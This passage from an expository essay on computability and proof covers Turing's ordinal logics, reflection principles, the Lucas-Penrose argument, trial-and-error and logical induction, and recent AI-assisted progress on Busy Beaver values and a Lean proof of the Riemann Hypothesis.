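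Local reflection adds, for each arithmetic statement S, the axiom "if T proves S, then S". Uniform reflection adds, for each property expressible in the language of arithmetic, the axiom "for every number x, if T proves that x has the property, then x has it". The difference matters when T proves that 0 has a property, that 1 has it, and so on for every number, but does not prove that all numbers have it. If we can show that T has all these separate proofs, uniform reflection lets us conclude that all numbers have the property.

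Local reflection, which adds axioms of the form "if T proves S, then S", is not enough for Turing's purpose. If T proves S, the axiom adds nothing, and if T does not prove S, the axiom follows from the true non-halting statement "T has no proof of S", because its condition is false. So a sequence of such steps that starts from PA, however long, proves only what follows from PA and the true non-halting statements. The Paris–Harrington theorem about finite combinatorics does not follow from those, so no such sequence proves it, although a single step of uniform reflection does.

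The results, as *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic* (2024) states them, are these.

| Added at each step to PA | What the stages prove, taken over all notations |
|---|---|
| consistency | whatever follows from PA and the true non-halting statements |
| local reflection | the same |
| uniform reflection | every true arithmetic statement |

The last row is Feferman's completeness theorem. Turing had conjectured completeness for statements of the form "for every x there is a y". Feferman refuted this for local reflection, but in the same paper he proved a stronger conclusion than Turing's for uniform reflection. *In Memoriam Solomon Feferman* reports both results, but accounts of his work sometimes give only the refutation. Urquhart (2006) does this in *Iterating under Con(T)*, a message to a logicians' mailing list, and a reader could easily conclude from it that Feferman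 had shown all such sequences to be incomplete.

Feferman's proof is notoriously difficult. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) found a much simpler one in *Feferman's completeness theorem*. It uses well-orders, orderings in which every descending sequence ends. The whole numbers in their usual order are an example, but the negative numbers are not, because you can count down through them forever.

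1. For any arithmetic statement S, one can write a program that arranges numbers in an order L, such that L is a well-order exactly if S is true.
2. PA, together with the principle of induction along L, proves S.
3. Repeating uniform reflection along L, and then once more, proves induction along L.

So this sequence of theories proves S if S is true. If S is false, L contains an endless descent and so does not represent an ordinal. The proof also gives exact bounds on the length of the sequence. A statement with three alternating phrases ("for all x there is a y such that for all z") needs a sequence no longer than ω + 1, and one with five needs no more than ω<sup>2</sup> + 1. Since these lengths are enough for statements of any difficulty, length is a poor measure of how hard a statement is to prove, and the difficulty lies in choosing L.

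### Recognizing a notation

Writing down a suitable notation for Turing's theorem is easy, because a program can turn any statement that a given machine never halts into a notation whose theory proves it. The program does this for false statements too, but then the "notation" represents no ordinal and the theory is inconsistent. A program that could tell which of these notations are genuine would solve the halting problem. Sorting all notations correctly is harder still, and even an oracle for every arithmetic truth could not do it.

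Fixing a single path that supplies one notation for each ordinal that has one could avoid sorting them, but the result depends on the path. *Consistency of formal systems* (Franzen 2003) points out that Feferman and Clifford Spector found paths along which even uniform reflection fails to prove some true non-halting statements. Other paths reach every arithmetic truth, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetic truths themselves, which greatly limits what the theorem shows about knowledge.

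A notation therefore works as advice that its recipient may have no way to check. For example, Lafitte proves that for every n, some notation gives a theory that proves the true upper bounds on the nth value of a Busy Beaver function. Lafitte constructs the notation by writing the true value into the program that lists the axioms. The program switches to a self-defeating axiom if it ever finds that the value is too small. Each n needs a different notation, and no single theory in the sequence proves bounds for every n.

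Feferman (1998), in *Ordinal logics*, describes a "boot-strap" condition, under which the process may use a notation only if one has already recognized it as genuine. If recognizing a notation means proving in an earlier theory that induction along it is valid, nobody can use a notation to bring in an unproved truth. But a program could then carry out the whole process by listing the theorems reached so far and adding a stage whenever one of them shows that induction along a new notation is valid. If everything the program lists is true, the list omits some arithmetic truths.

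Turing explained the purpose of his ordinal logics by distinguishing ingenuity, which finds proofs within a system, from intuition, which makes judgements that do not come from conscious reasoning. Given enough time, a search through all possible proofs can replace ingenuity, but recognizing an ordinal notation still takes intuition. Turing added that intuitive judgements are often but not always correct. A model that finds proofs for a checker does the work he assigned to ingenuity, but somebody still has to judge which axioms the checker should accept.

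### How mathematicians defend new axioms

In practice, set theorists who want stronger axioms propose axioms saying that new infinite sets exist. An inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size that cannot be reached by forming the set of all subsets of a smaller set, or by combining smaller sets when there are fewer of them than that size. If such a size exists, the sets built below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so ZFC is consistent. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that inaccessible cardinals exist.

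Writing about the continuum hypothesis in 1947, Kurt Gödel distinguished two reasons for accepting an axiom without proof. The axiom may follow naturally from the concept of a set, or it may be so fruitful that we should accept it much as we accept a well-tested physical theory. In *Believing the Axioms* (1988), the philosopher Penelope Maddy surveyed the arguments set theorists give for axioms and called the two kinds of reason intrinsic and extrinsic.

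The intrinsic case for inaccessible cardinals is that the process of building sets has no natural place to stop. The first infinite size can't be reached from the finite ones, and it would be odd if no larger size were similarly out of reach of those below it. Arguments like this become weaker as the axioms become stronger. William Reinhardt proposed an extremely strong axiom in the late 1960s, and by 1971 Kenneth Kunen had proved that it contradicts ZFC.

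Extrinsic arguments for an axiom are based on what it proves. In one kind of game, two players take turns naming whole numbers forever, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a set fixed in advance. In 1970 Donald Martin assumed that a measurable cardinal exists, which is much stronger than assuming an inaccessible one, and proved that for every set in a large class, one of the players has a winning strategy. Five years later he proved this for the Borel sets, an important part of that class, without the extra assumption. Gödel had asked for this kind of evidence, a consequence that mathematicians first find with the new axiom and later confirm without it. It resembles a successful prediction, though it tests only consequences that can also be proved from weaker axioms.

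Supporters also point out that large cardinal axioms, which people proposed for different reasons, seem to form a single line when ranked by consistency strength. The logician Joel David Hamkins stresses that the full ranking of theories is not a line, since some theories are incomparable, and that it contains infinite sequences in which each theory is weaker than the one before. The usual counterexamples are artificial sentences in Gödel's style, and many set theorists reply that the natural axioms still line up. Their reply depends on what counts as natural, which nobody has defined.

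When a theory with basic arithmetic proves that a machine never halts, the theory only has to be consistent for the result to be correct. If the machine did halt, the theory could also prove that by tracing the run, which would be a contradiction. The theory that House's 493-state machine searches proves that the 215-state machine runs forever, and this is correct if the theory is consistent, whether or not subtle cardinals exist in any deeper sense. If the theory is inconsistent, a long enough search will find a contradiction. Decades of work on large cardinals have found none, which is some evidence for these conclusions but not a proof.

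None of these arguments requires an ability that a program is known to lack. A model could propose axioms, explore their consequences and compare them with established results. Its judgements could be wrong, as Reinhardt's was.

### The Lucas-Penrose argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can do something here that no program can, and the physicist Roger Penrose argued the same in two later books. Their argument, in terms of the programs used so far, is as follows.

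1. Suppose a program P lists exactly the arithmetic statements that a certain mathematician could ever come to know, given unlimited time.
2. Whatever the mathematician knows is true, so P is consistent.
3. From P's text, the mathematician can construct Gödel's machine G, which halts only if P lists "G never halts".
4. The mathematician knows that P is consistent, and so knows that G never halts.
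5. By Gödel's argument, P never lists "G never halts".
6. The mathematician therefore knows something that P does not list, which contradicts the first step. So there is no such program.

Most critics reject step 4. Hilary Putnam had already answered an earlier version of the argument in 1960. The mathematician can prove only that if P is consistent, then G never halts, and P can list that conditional too. Step 2 shows that P is consistent, but not that the mathematician could know this, since P might be an enormously complicated program.

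Mathematicians who know that their own methods are sound can conclude that P is sound only if they also know that P correctly describes those methods. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument shows at most that if I am a machine, I cannot know which one. Timothy Carlson later proved that even the stronger claim "I know that I am a machine, but not which" is consistent with standard assumptions about knowledge.

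A language model might be better placed than a person to know which program it is, since its developers could give it its code and weights. But it would also need to know that everything it asserts is true, and the code and weights would not establish that. An ordinary model asserts some falsehoods, and a consistent theory cannot prove even its own consistency.

Penrose had already concluded, as Cole Wyeth quotes him in the essay *Paradigms for computation*, that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound calculation procedure". This may well be right, but Penrose then infers that mathematical understanding is not calculation at all. His argument is equally consistent with a calculation that is sometimes wrong, or with a sound one that nobody can know is sound. Gottlob Frege's experience supports the first possibility, since he was confident of his axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand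 Russell found a contradiction in them.

In 1995, Feferman found errors in the logic of Penrose's argument, though he thought a careful author could repair some of them. His more serious objection was to the picture of mathematicians as devices that list theorems from fixed axioms. He later suggested that people may follow finitely many rules without being confined to one theory. For instance, someone who accepts induction will apply it to any new concept they come to understand, not only to properties that the language of PA can express. This account of practice is plausible, but it does not show that people can do what no program can, because if the new concepts come from a computable source, a single program can again describe the whole process.

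A program can add consistency statements to a theory just as a person can. This weakens another defense of Lucas, that a person can always add one more to whatever a machine has. Beyond the finite stages, both need notations for ordinals, and I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that there was no reason to think people have an unlimited ability to find them. *Progressions of theories*, a message on the logicians' mailing list, states that a theory reached by reflection formalizes part of our knowledge only if we know that its notation represents an ordinal.

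### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could ever settle. If a program listed exactly the statements that people could prove, and all of them were true, it would leave some such problem unsettled, as any program that lists only true statements does. People could not settle that problem either.

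Gödel considered this "either, or" established. He favoured the first alternative but did not claim that his theorems proved it. Both alternatives could be true, since a mind that no program matches could still have problems it cannot solve, as a machine with a halting oracle does. The statement depends on an idealized notion of what people could prove with unlimited time, and it is unclear whether that notion is precise enough to be computable or not.

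### Axioms from experience

Wyeth thinks that both sides inherited a misleading picture of a computer as a fixed set of instructions that "ran in a dark room" and wrote its output on a tape. On that picture, incompleteness seemed to show that nobody could automate proposing axioms, since a computer can produce only axioms that a program can list. But people go out into the world, and their experience informs the axioms they explore. Computers can now do the same, because developers have connected them to sensors and to an internet of text far larger than their own code.

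This describes well how axioms arise, at least for arithmetic and geometry. Large cardinals came more from reflection on mathematics than from any sensor, although the evidence from their consequences is also a kind of experience. The essay is less convincing about history. Wyeth suggests that logicians did not study algorithms that sometimes fail, but Turing discussed fallible machines in 1947, and de Leeuw and colleagues analysed machines that toss coins in 1956. Turing's oracle machines also consult something outside themselves. Wyeth acknowledges that the theory allows input but objects that it never made large, messy input central.

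A comment under the essay gives the main reply, which treats the world as an oracle for a connected computer. If the world is uncomputable, as Penrose believes, machines connected to it can benefit too, and the argument that only people escape the limit fails. If the world is computable, so are the people in it, and any valid limit on machines also applies to them. In that case, the merging argument treats the model, its teachers and their surroundings as one large program. If that program asserts only truths, it never asserts some arithmetic truth, however much experience went into its axioms.

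Wyeth would probably answer that such a bound has little bearing on real machines. In the essay, Wyeth argues that logicians made no specific errors but still became irrelevant to the limits of AI, because their assumptions no longer describe systems that observe and adapt. Wyeth also notes that for any fixed input size, some circuit solves the halting problem by storing a table of the answers. Limits on solving a problem for all inputs may never matter to a system that encounters only some of them.

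The bound on the combined program is nearly useless for prediction. Nobody can write that program down, so nobody can construct the particular statement it misses. Its size is also uncertain. Another commenter notes that if the laws of physics are simple, the world may have a short description. Someone objects in reply that an agent inside the world also needs information about its own location, which could take very many bits.

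But Wyeth's point does not help a model whose proofs must pass a fixed checker, because the model's experience does not change the checker's axioms.

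## Answers without proof

Without a checker, a program can give correct answers that it cannot prove. A single program can even end up with the right answer to every halting question, if it may start with a wrong answer and correct it later.

### Trial and error

Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what a procedure could decide if it could change its answer any finite number of times. Its last answer must be correct, but nobody needs to be able to tell which answer is last. E. Mark Gold described the same idea in the same issue of the journal.

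For the halting problem, the procedure is very simple.

1. Answer "never halts".
2. Run the machine one step at a time.
3. If the machine halts, change the answer to "halts".

For the two-state machine that halts on its sixth step, the procedure answers "never halts" for five steps and then changes its answer to "halts". For the altered machine that keeps moving right, its answer of "never halts" is correct from the start. For the five-state champion, the procedure gives the wrong answer for 47,176,869 steps.

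The answer changes at most once, and the final answer is right for every machine. This does not contradict Turing's theorem, because the procedure never shows that an answer of "never halts" is final. If a program could calculate how long to wait before trusting that answer, it could calculate an upper bound on BB(n).

The procedure violates premise 2 because it makes a false statement about every machine that runs for a while before halting. Unlike a theory with a false axiom, it eventually withdraws each false statement.

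### Approaching BB(n) from below

A similar method finds Busy Beaver numbers. A program runs all the n-state machines in parallel, one step at a time, and reports the length of the longest run that has ended so far. The reported number is never too high, and it is correct from step BB(n) onwards. For two states it reaches 6 on the sixth step and stays there, but nothing in the output shows that 6 is final.

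Busy Beaver records have risen in much the same way, although researchers use shortcuts to simulate long runs. For five states, BusyBeaverWiki lists a run of 11,798,826 steps from August 1989, followed a month later by runs of 23,554,764 and 47,176,870 steps, the last of which was already the true value. For six states, the wiki lists the early records, and Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* describes the later ones.

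| Date | Longest known halting run of a six-state machine |
|---|---|
| November 1964 | 436 steps |
| December 1982 | 4,208,824 steps |
| January 1990 | 8,690,333,381,690,951 steps |
| 2007 | a number with nearly 3,000 digits |
| 2010 | a number with over 30,000 digits |
| 2022 | more than a tower of fifteen 10s |
| 16 June 2025 | more than a tower of ten million 10s |

The 2010 record stood for 12 years, and the last one in the table stood for nine days. A record's age is therefore poor evidence that it is final.

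A halting question can be answered with at most one change of answer, but no fixed number of changes is enough to find BB(n) for every n. Suppose some method always needed at most ten changes. A program containing n and the exact number of changes for that n could run the method, wait for the last change, and then print BB(n). This program would be only slightly longer than n written in binary, and for large n no program that short can print BB(n).

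### How far trial and error reaches

Putnam proved that trial and error settles exactly the families of questions that a program with a halting oracle could decide. *On the Arithmetical Complexity of Models* calls this standard result the limit lemma and credits it to Shoenfield.

- Suppose a program with a halting oracle can decide the questions. We can run it without the oracle by using the trial-and-error procedure's current answers instead, and repeat the run with more and more steps. The program consults the oracle only finitely many times before it answers, so eventually all the answers it relies on are right, and so is its own.
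- Suppose trial and error can settle the questions. A program with a halting oracle can run that method and, after each answer, ask whether a search for a later change would ever halt. Once the oracle says no, the answer is final.

Putnam also showed that a method with a fixed limit on how often it changes its answer can settle exactly the questions that combine a fixed number of halting questions using "and", "or" and "not". For example, a program needs at most two changes to settle whether machine A halts and machine B does not. It starts with "no", switches to "yes" if A halts first, and returns to "no" if B halts later.

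Trial and error cannot correctly answer every question about whether something happens infinitely often, because a halting oracle cannot decide them all. For example, a program might search for pairs of primes two apart, answering "infinitely many" whenever it finds one and "finitely many" after a long gap. If there are infinitely many pairs with long enough gaps between them, its answer will never settle. A program that always says "infinitely many" may well be right about prime pairs, but it will be wrong about other searches.

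### Logical induction

The trial-and-error procedure gives the same output, "never halts", for a machine that people have studied for years and one that nobody has examined, with no indication of how confident to be in either case. Probabilities could express the difference, but standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about logical facts. A true claim about a distant digit of π follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

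*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces perfect consistency with a weaker requirement, described in terms of a market. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the probability assigned to the sentence that day. A separate program publishes the theorems of some theory, such as PA, a few at a time.

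The traders in this market are programs that buy and sell shares. The time a trader may take to choose its trades on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n. We value a trader's holdings under every labelling of sentences as true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems published so far true. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, over all days and all such labellings, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can exploit the market.

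For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents. A trader that buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the theorem is published, and afterwards gains 50 cents a day forever. So a logical inductor cannot keep this price.

The criterion also constrains the prices of sentences that the theory can neither prove nor refute. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "A or B" is published, the shares are worth at least $10 under every permitted labelling. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a market paid out only on proofs, its prices would be estimates of whether a sentence is provable. An unprovable sentence can have a positive price because shares are valued under every permitted labelling.

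Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices for any theory whose axioms a program can list. Each day, their algorithm combines more and more traders into one, limits their budgets, and looks for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. Suitable prices exist because traders must adjust their orders gradually as prices change.

| Sentence | Price |
|---|---|
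| a theorem | approaches 1 |
| a sentence the theory refutes | approaches 0 |
| an independent sentence | settles strictly between 0 and 1 |
| the nth theorem in a list that a fast program can write out | close to 1 by day n, for large n, however long its proof |
| the nth sentence in a list that looks random to fast methods, with a share p of its sentences true | close to p on day n, for large n |

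By the last property, a claim that a distant digit of π is 7 gets a probability of about 10% if no fast method can predict the digit.

The price of an independent sentence cannot approach 0 because a trader could buy one share for 50 cents when the price falls below 50 cents, another for 25 cents when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 but would own more and more shares, each of which could still be worth $1.

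This makes logical induction less successful than trial and error on some halting questions. If ZF is consistent, the probability that a logical inductor based on ZF assigns to the 215-state machine running forever does not approach 1, because ZF cannot prove that the machine never halts. That probability is not even guaranteed to be high. The inductor does better on questions with a deadline. For any computable function f, the probability it assigns on day n to the machine halting within f(n) steps approaches 0.

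No program can compute the final prices. If one could, another program could toss coins to choose truth values with those probabilities and would almost certainly produce a consistent completion of PA, which Jockusch and Soare's theorem rules out.

A program also cannot calculate how long to wait for the prices to become accurate. Suppose that, for any sentence and any level below 100%, it could calculate a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether its price is ever below one of these levels after the corresponding day. One or the other would always happen, because the price of a sentence that is not a theorem settles below 100%. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA.

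Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". Its guarantees also don't cover any particular day, since an algorithm can assign nonsense probabilities on finitely many days and still be a logical inductor. The guarantees show that good long-run estimates are possible without proof, but not how far to trust the probability that a language model gives today.

### A random walk for Antihydra

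Busy Beaver researchers use more specific arguments. They call a machine "probviously" halting or non-halting (from "probably" and "obviously") if a probabilistic argument strongly favours one answer but nobody has proved it. According to BusyBeaverWiki, by February 2026 they had used such arguments to classify all but one of the known six-state "Cryptids", machines whose halting questions resemble the Collatz conjecture.

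The best-known example is Antihydra, an obstacle to determining BB(6). The contributor mxdys reported its apparently random behaviour in June 2024, and another contributor, Racheline, soon worked out the rules behind it. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reduces these rules to a short program with two numbers, h and c, which start at 8 and 0.

1. If h is even, add 2 to c. If h is odd, subtract 1 from c.
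2. Halt if c is −1.
3. Otherwise, add half of h to h, rounding the half down, and return to step 1.

| Round | h | Even or odd | c after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | even | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | even | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | even | 6 |
| 4 | 27 | odd | 5 |
| 5 | 40 | even | 7 |
| 6 | 60 | even | 9 |

Antihydra therefore halts only if the odd values of h at some point number more than twice the even ones. Suppose that each value is equally likely to be even or odd, independently of the others. Then c follows a random walk that goes up by 2 or down by 1, and rises by half a point per round on average. Let P(n) be the probability that it ever reaches −1 from n. After one round the walk is at n − 1 or n + 2, so

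P(n) = ½ P(n − 1) + ½ P(n + 2).

Trying P(n) = x<sup>n+1</sup> gives x<sup>3</sup> − 2x + 1 = 0, which factors into (x − 1)(x<sup>2</sup> + x − 1) = 0. The solution that shrinks towards 0 as n grows is x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. So

P(n) ≈ 0.618<sup>n+1</sup>.

The formula gives a 62% chance of halting at the start, when c is 0. After the six rounds in the table, the chance is below 1%. Researchers have simulated 2<sup>38</sup> rounds, about 275 billion, and c is then above 2<sup>37</sup>, which puts the chance below 10<sup>−28,000,000,000</sup>.

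Since c falls by at most 1 per round, the simulation also proves, without any assumption about randomness, that Antihydra cannot halt for at least another 137 billion rounds.

The tiny probability depends on treating the values of h as coin tosses, although the rules determine every one of them. The simulation supports this, because c has grown at about the predicted rate. But the first 275 billion rounds cannot show that the pattern continues forever. BusyBeaverWiki connects the question to a long-standing unsolved problem of Kurt Mahler's about the powers of 3/2. The realistic doubt about Antihydra is whether the coin-toss model is right, and the probability calculated from the model does not measure that doubt.

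If PA cannot prove that Antihydra runs forever, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to "Antihydra halts" cannot settle below C × 2<sup>−κ</sup>, where C is a fixed positive constant and κ is roughly the program-size complexity of the sentence. A few thousand bits are more than enough to state Antihydra's rules, and 2<sup>−3000</sup> is about 10<sup>−903</sup>. Unless C is extraordinarily small, the inductor will always assign halting a far higher probability than the random walk suggests.

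### Turing on infallibility

Turing said in his 1947 *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* that an infallible machine cannot also be intelligent. He was answering an objection much like the one Lucas made later. No machine can separate the provable formulas of certain systems from the unprovable ones with certainty, so a machine built for this task must sometimes fail to answer. According to the objection, a mathematician would look for new methods and should eventually be able to decide any given formula.

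Turing replied that the comparison was unfair. He argued that people forgive mathematicians' blunders when they try new techniques, so a machine should also be allowed occasional wrong answers. He said the theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that "makes no pretence at infallibility". He also said that mathematicians have extensive training, and that a machine would similarly need contact with people to adapt to their standards.

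This answers the objection well, but the remark is stronger than the theorems support. A language model with a proof checker can be infallible and still prove a great deal, because it can leave questions unanswered.

Allowing mistakes is also not enough to overcome the halting problem. By the majority-vote argument, no coin-tossing program that gives a single final answer can be reliable on every halting question. Trial and error succeeds because there is no time limit on corrections, but a language model that answers only once can't make corrections.

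An uncertified answer is also unsafe to build on. To determine BB(6), researchers must be right about every machine they say never halts, since a single mistake could make the value too low. If they had 1,000 unproved cases and an independent 99.9% chance of being right about each, they would have only about a 37% chance of getting them all right. The errors might not be independent, because a flaw in the coin-toss model for Antihydra could also affect predictions about similar machines.

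A system's good track record on halting questions helps less than one might expect, because it covers only machines that halt fairly soon or that someone has managed to analyse. People most need the system's judgement about the other machines.

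## How close AI mathematics comes to the limit

Mathematicians have proved Busy Beaver values only up to BB(5). The cut-off for ZF lies between 6 and 215 states, so mathematicians may be anywhere from 1 to 210 states away from the limit. AI has considerably sped up work on six-state machines, but the hardest of these pose problems similar to the Collatz conjecture, and nobody has solved those problems with or without AI.

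### The proof of BB(5)

There are 16,679,880,978,201 possible five-state tables. Blanchard and colleagues avoided examining most of them individually by starting with an empty table and filling it in as the machine ran. Whenever a machine reached a blank entry, their program made one copy for each way of filling it. A machine whose first entry is "write 0, move right, stay in state A" never uses the other nine entries, so deciding whether it halts covers 21<sup>9</sup> tables, about 794 billion. The program also introduced new states in a fixed order to avoid examining the same machine under different names. This left 181,385,789 machines.

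Of these, 48,379,894 halt. To prove that each of the other 133,005,895 never halts, the collaboration wrote programs called deciders. A decider may return no answer, but any answer it returns is correct. A configuration is a machine's state, head position and tape contents. Most deciders look for a set of configurations with three properties.

1. It contains the starting configuration, with a blank tape.
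2. One step from any configuration in the set leads to another configuration in the set.
3. The machine does not halt in any configuration in the set.

A machine that starts inside such a set can never leave it, so it never halts. The set may contain configurations that the machine never reaches, so a decider can use a crude description of the tape. One decider records only which short strings can occur on each side of the head. Another treats a block that repeats more than a few times as if it might repeat any number of times.

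| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| short runs that halt or begin to loop | 175,373,810 |
| short strings near the head | 6,005,142 |
| repeated blocks | 6,577 |
| long runs that halt | 183 |
| sets described by a finite automaton | 63 |
| individual proofs | 14 |

The last row comes from 13 individual proofs, one of which covers two machines. One of these machines, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for about 5.42 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps and then repeats a pattern every 8,468,569,863 steps. Skelet #17 was the last machine to be settled, and its Rocq proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

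In 2024 the anonymous contributor mxdys put the whole argument into Rocq, including the enumeration. Rocq checks a proof that each decider is correct and then runs the deciders, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. To check the result, someone who trusts Rocq only has to read a 121-line file that contains the theorem and its definitions. The contributors did not use AI code completion in this proof. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

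### The state of BB(6)

The same enumeration gives about 33 billion six-state machines. Researchers call the unsettled ones holdouts, and count machines with equivalent behaviour once. BusyBeaverWiki's *TYBR*, a review of research in 2025, reports that the number of holdouts fell from 3,571 to 1,326 that year. According to BusyBeaverWiki, it was 1,314 in January 2026 and then fell faster.

| Date in 2026 | Holdouts for BB(6) |
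|---|---|
| end of January | 1,314 |
| end of February | 1,214 |
| end of July | 1,064 |
| 31 August | 999 |
| 16 September | 855 |
| 30 September | 797 |

Researchers settled 202 machines in September, almost as many as in the previous six months. BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of the increase to AI solvers.

Two new obstacles appear at six states. One is that a machine can halt after too many steps for direct simulation to reach the end. The longest known halting run takes more steps than the third tower of 10s described earlier. Researchers proved in Rocq that the machine with this run halts, then estimated the number of steps by hand from rules that summarize very long stretches of the run.

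The other obstacle is the Collatz-like machines, such as Antihydra. Antihydra halts only if, at some point, the odd values of a growing number h outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Predicting whether h will be odd k rounds from now requires its last k + 1 binary digits. A decider that keeps only a fixed number of digits must therefore allow for both odd and even values in later rounds. The cases it allows for then include a run of odd values long enough to make the machine halt, so it can't prove that the machine runs forever. Settling Antihydra seems to require a theorem about how the digits of such numbers behave, and mathematicians have few methods for proving one.

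Blanchard and colleagues list about a dozen such machines with six states. Another open machine follows a pair of numbers, starting with a = 1 and b = 2. If a is at least b, the pair becomes (a − b, 4b + 2). Otherwise it becomes (2a + 1, b − a). The machine halts if the two numbers are ever equal. The pairs begin (1, 2), (3, 1), (2, 6), (5, 4), (1, 18), and nobody has proved that the two numbers in a pair never match. Amir Ben-Amram showed in 2015 that rules of this general type can imitate any Turing machine, so no program can decide whether the process halts for every set of such rules.

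### Language models on Busy Beaver problems

Early results were modest. Blanchard and colleagues cite a test in which AI systems proved 58 of the first 100 lemmas in the four-state part of the Rocq proof. In January 2026, Nick Drozd, who searches for Busy Beaver champions, posted about an AI reproduction of Lin's 1960s proof of the three-state case. Reproducing a published proof is weak evidence of ability, because the model's training data may have included accounts of it.

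New results followed in Fractran, a programming language in which a program is a list of fractions. The program starts with a whole number, multiplies it by the first fraction in the list that gives another whole number, and repeats until no fraction does. Fractran has its own Busy Beaver function, BBf(n), where n measures the length of the program. At the end of 2025, 397 programs of size 21 were still unsettled. In March 2026, BusyBeaverWiki reported a tentative proof, made with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, that BBf(21) is 31,957,632.

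At size 22, the researchers encountered Fenrir, a family of Collatz-like programs. By April, BusyBeaverWiki listed everything else at that size as solved. In August, a contributor had Claude Opus 4.8 write two deciders for size 23, which reduced the number of unsettled programs from 21,233 to 694. Further work with the model left 13. The model helped settle thousands of programs in a few days, but 12 of the remaining 13 behave like Antihydra, the kind of problem that people could not solve either.

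The Beeping Busy Beaver function (BBB) outgrows every function that a program with an oracle for BB can compute. BusyBeaverWiki reports that on 2 August a user called carrino finished proving that BBB(4) is 32,779,478. Drozd had found the machine that attains this value in 2021. Carrino used Claude to settle the last 290 machines in a Rocq proof.

Claude also helped translate the BB(5) proof from Rocq to Lean. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Marcelo Fornet had translated the proofs for all but two machines by 14 July, and the proof for the last one, Skelet #1, followed on 25 July. A second system has now checked the proof, although the mathematical ideas are the same.

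For six states, mxdys reported in August that a language model had produced proofs for 20 holdouts, along with 32 other Rocq proofs, and had found settings for existing deciders that settled ten more machines. Reviewers had confirmed only two of the 20 proofs by the end of that month, but by early September mxdys had solved 16 of the 20 machines, all of one type. Later in September, the contributor prurq reported using GPT-6 and Aristotle, an AI prover, to solve 21 of the 60 holdouts with two states and five symbols.

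AI also helped lower the known upper bound on ZF's cut-off by shrinking the machine used to establish it. Proofs of new Busy Beaver values raise the lower bound.

### Grading AI by Busy Beaver values

Blanchard and colleagues propose using Busy Beaver numbers as a benchmark for machine intelligence. An AI system would have to prove known values or make progress on unknown ones. Its grade could be the largest n for which it proves the value of BB(n).

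Such a scale would be hard to cheat if a proof checker did the grading, but its grades would be very unevenly spaced. The four-state case involves 858,909 machines, and deciders settle all of them. The five-state case has about 200 times as many and requires 13 individual proofs. For six states, a system would have to settle whether Antihydra halts, so it could improve enormously and still stay at grade 5. The proofs for up to five states are public, so a high grade on those would partly reflect memorization.

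Counting the six-state holdouts a system can settle would give a finer measure. It would mostly test skill at finding patterns in a machine's behaviour and turning them into formal proofs. It would be a much weaker test of the ability to build a new theory, which settling Antihydra probably requires. If ZF is consistent and the checker implements ZF, no system's grade can ever exceed 214.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

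The Riemann hypothesis is usually stated in terms of a function of complex numbers, which makes it look unlike a question about a program. In 2002, however, Jeffrey Lagarias proved that it is equivalent to a statement about the divisors of whole numbers. For each n, let σ(n) be the sum of its divisors, and let H<sub>n</sub> = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly if, for every n,

σ(n) ≤ H<sub>n</sub> + e<sup>H<sub>n</sub></sup> ln H<sub>n</sub>.

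For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 sum to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32. A program can test each n in turn, calculating the right-hand side to as many decimal places as it needs, and halt at the first exception. The hypothesis is therefore true exactly when this program never halts.

People had built machines of this kind before anyone had a proof. The 744-state machine of Aaronson, Matiyasevich and O'Rear uses a different equivalent statement. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia published a machine with 120 states.

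On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after four checks.

1. The formal statement is the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
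2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

So the 744-state and 120-state machines will run forever, assuming that their builders made no mistake in the tables.

The fourth check also addresses a weakness in the idea that a checker sets the ceiling. A real checker is a program, and a bug could let it accept a falsehood. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, in Lean and in other systems. In response, Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. That proof assumes set theory. Because the proof implies that the logic con-leche checks is consistent, it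 had to assume something beyond that logic, by the second incompleteness theorem.

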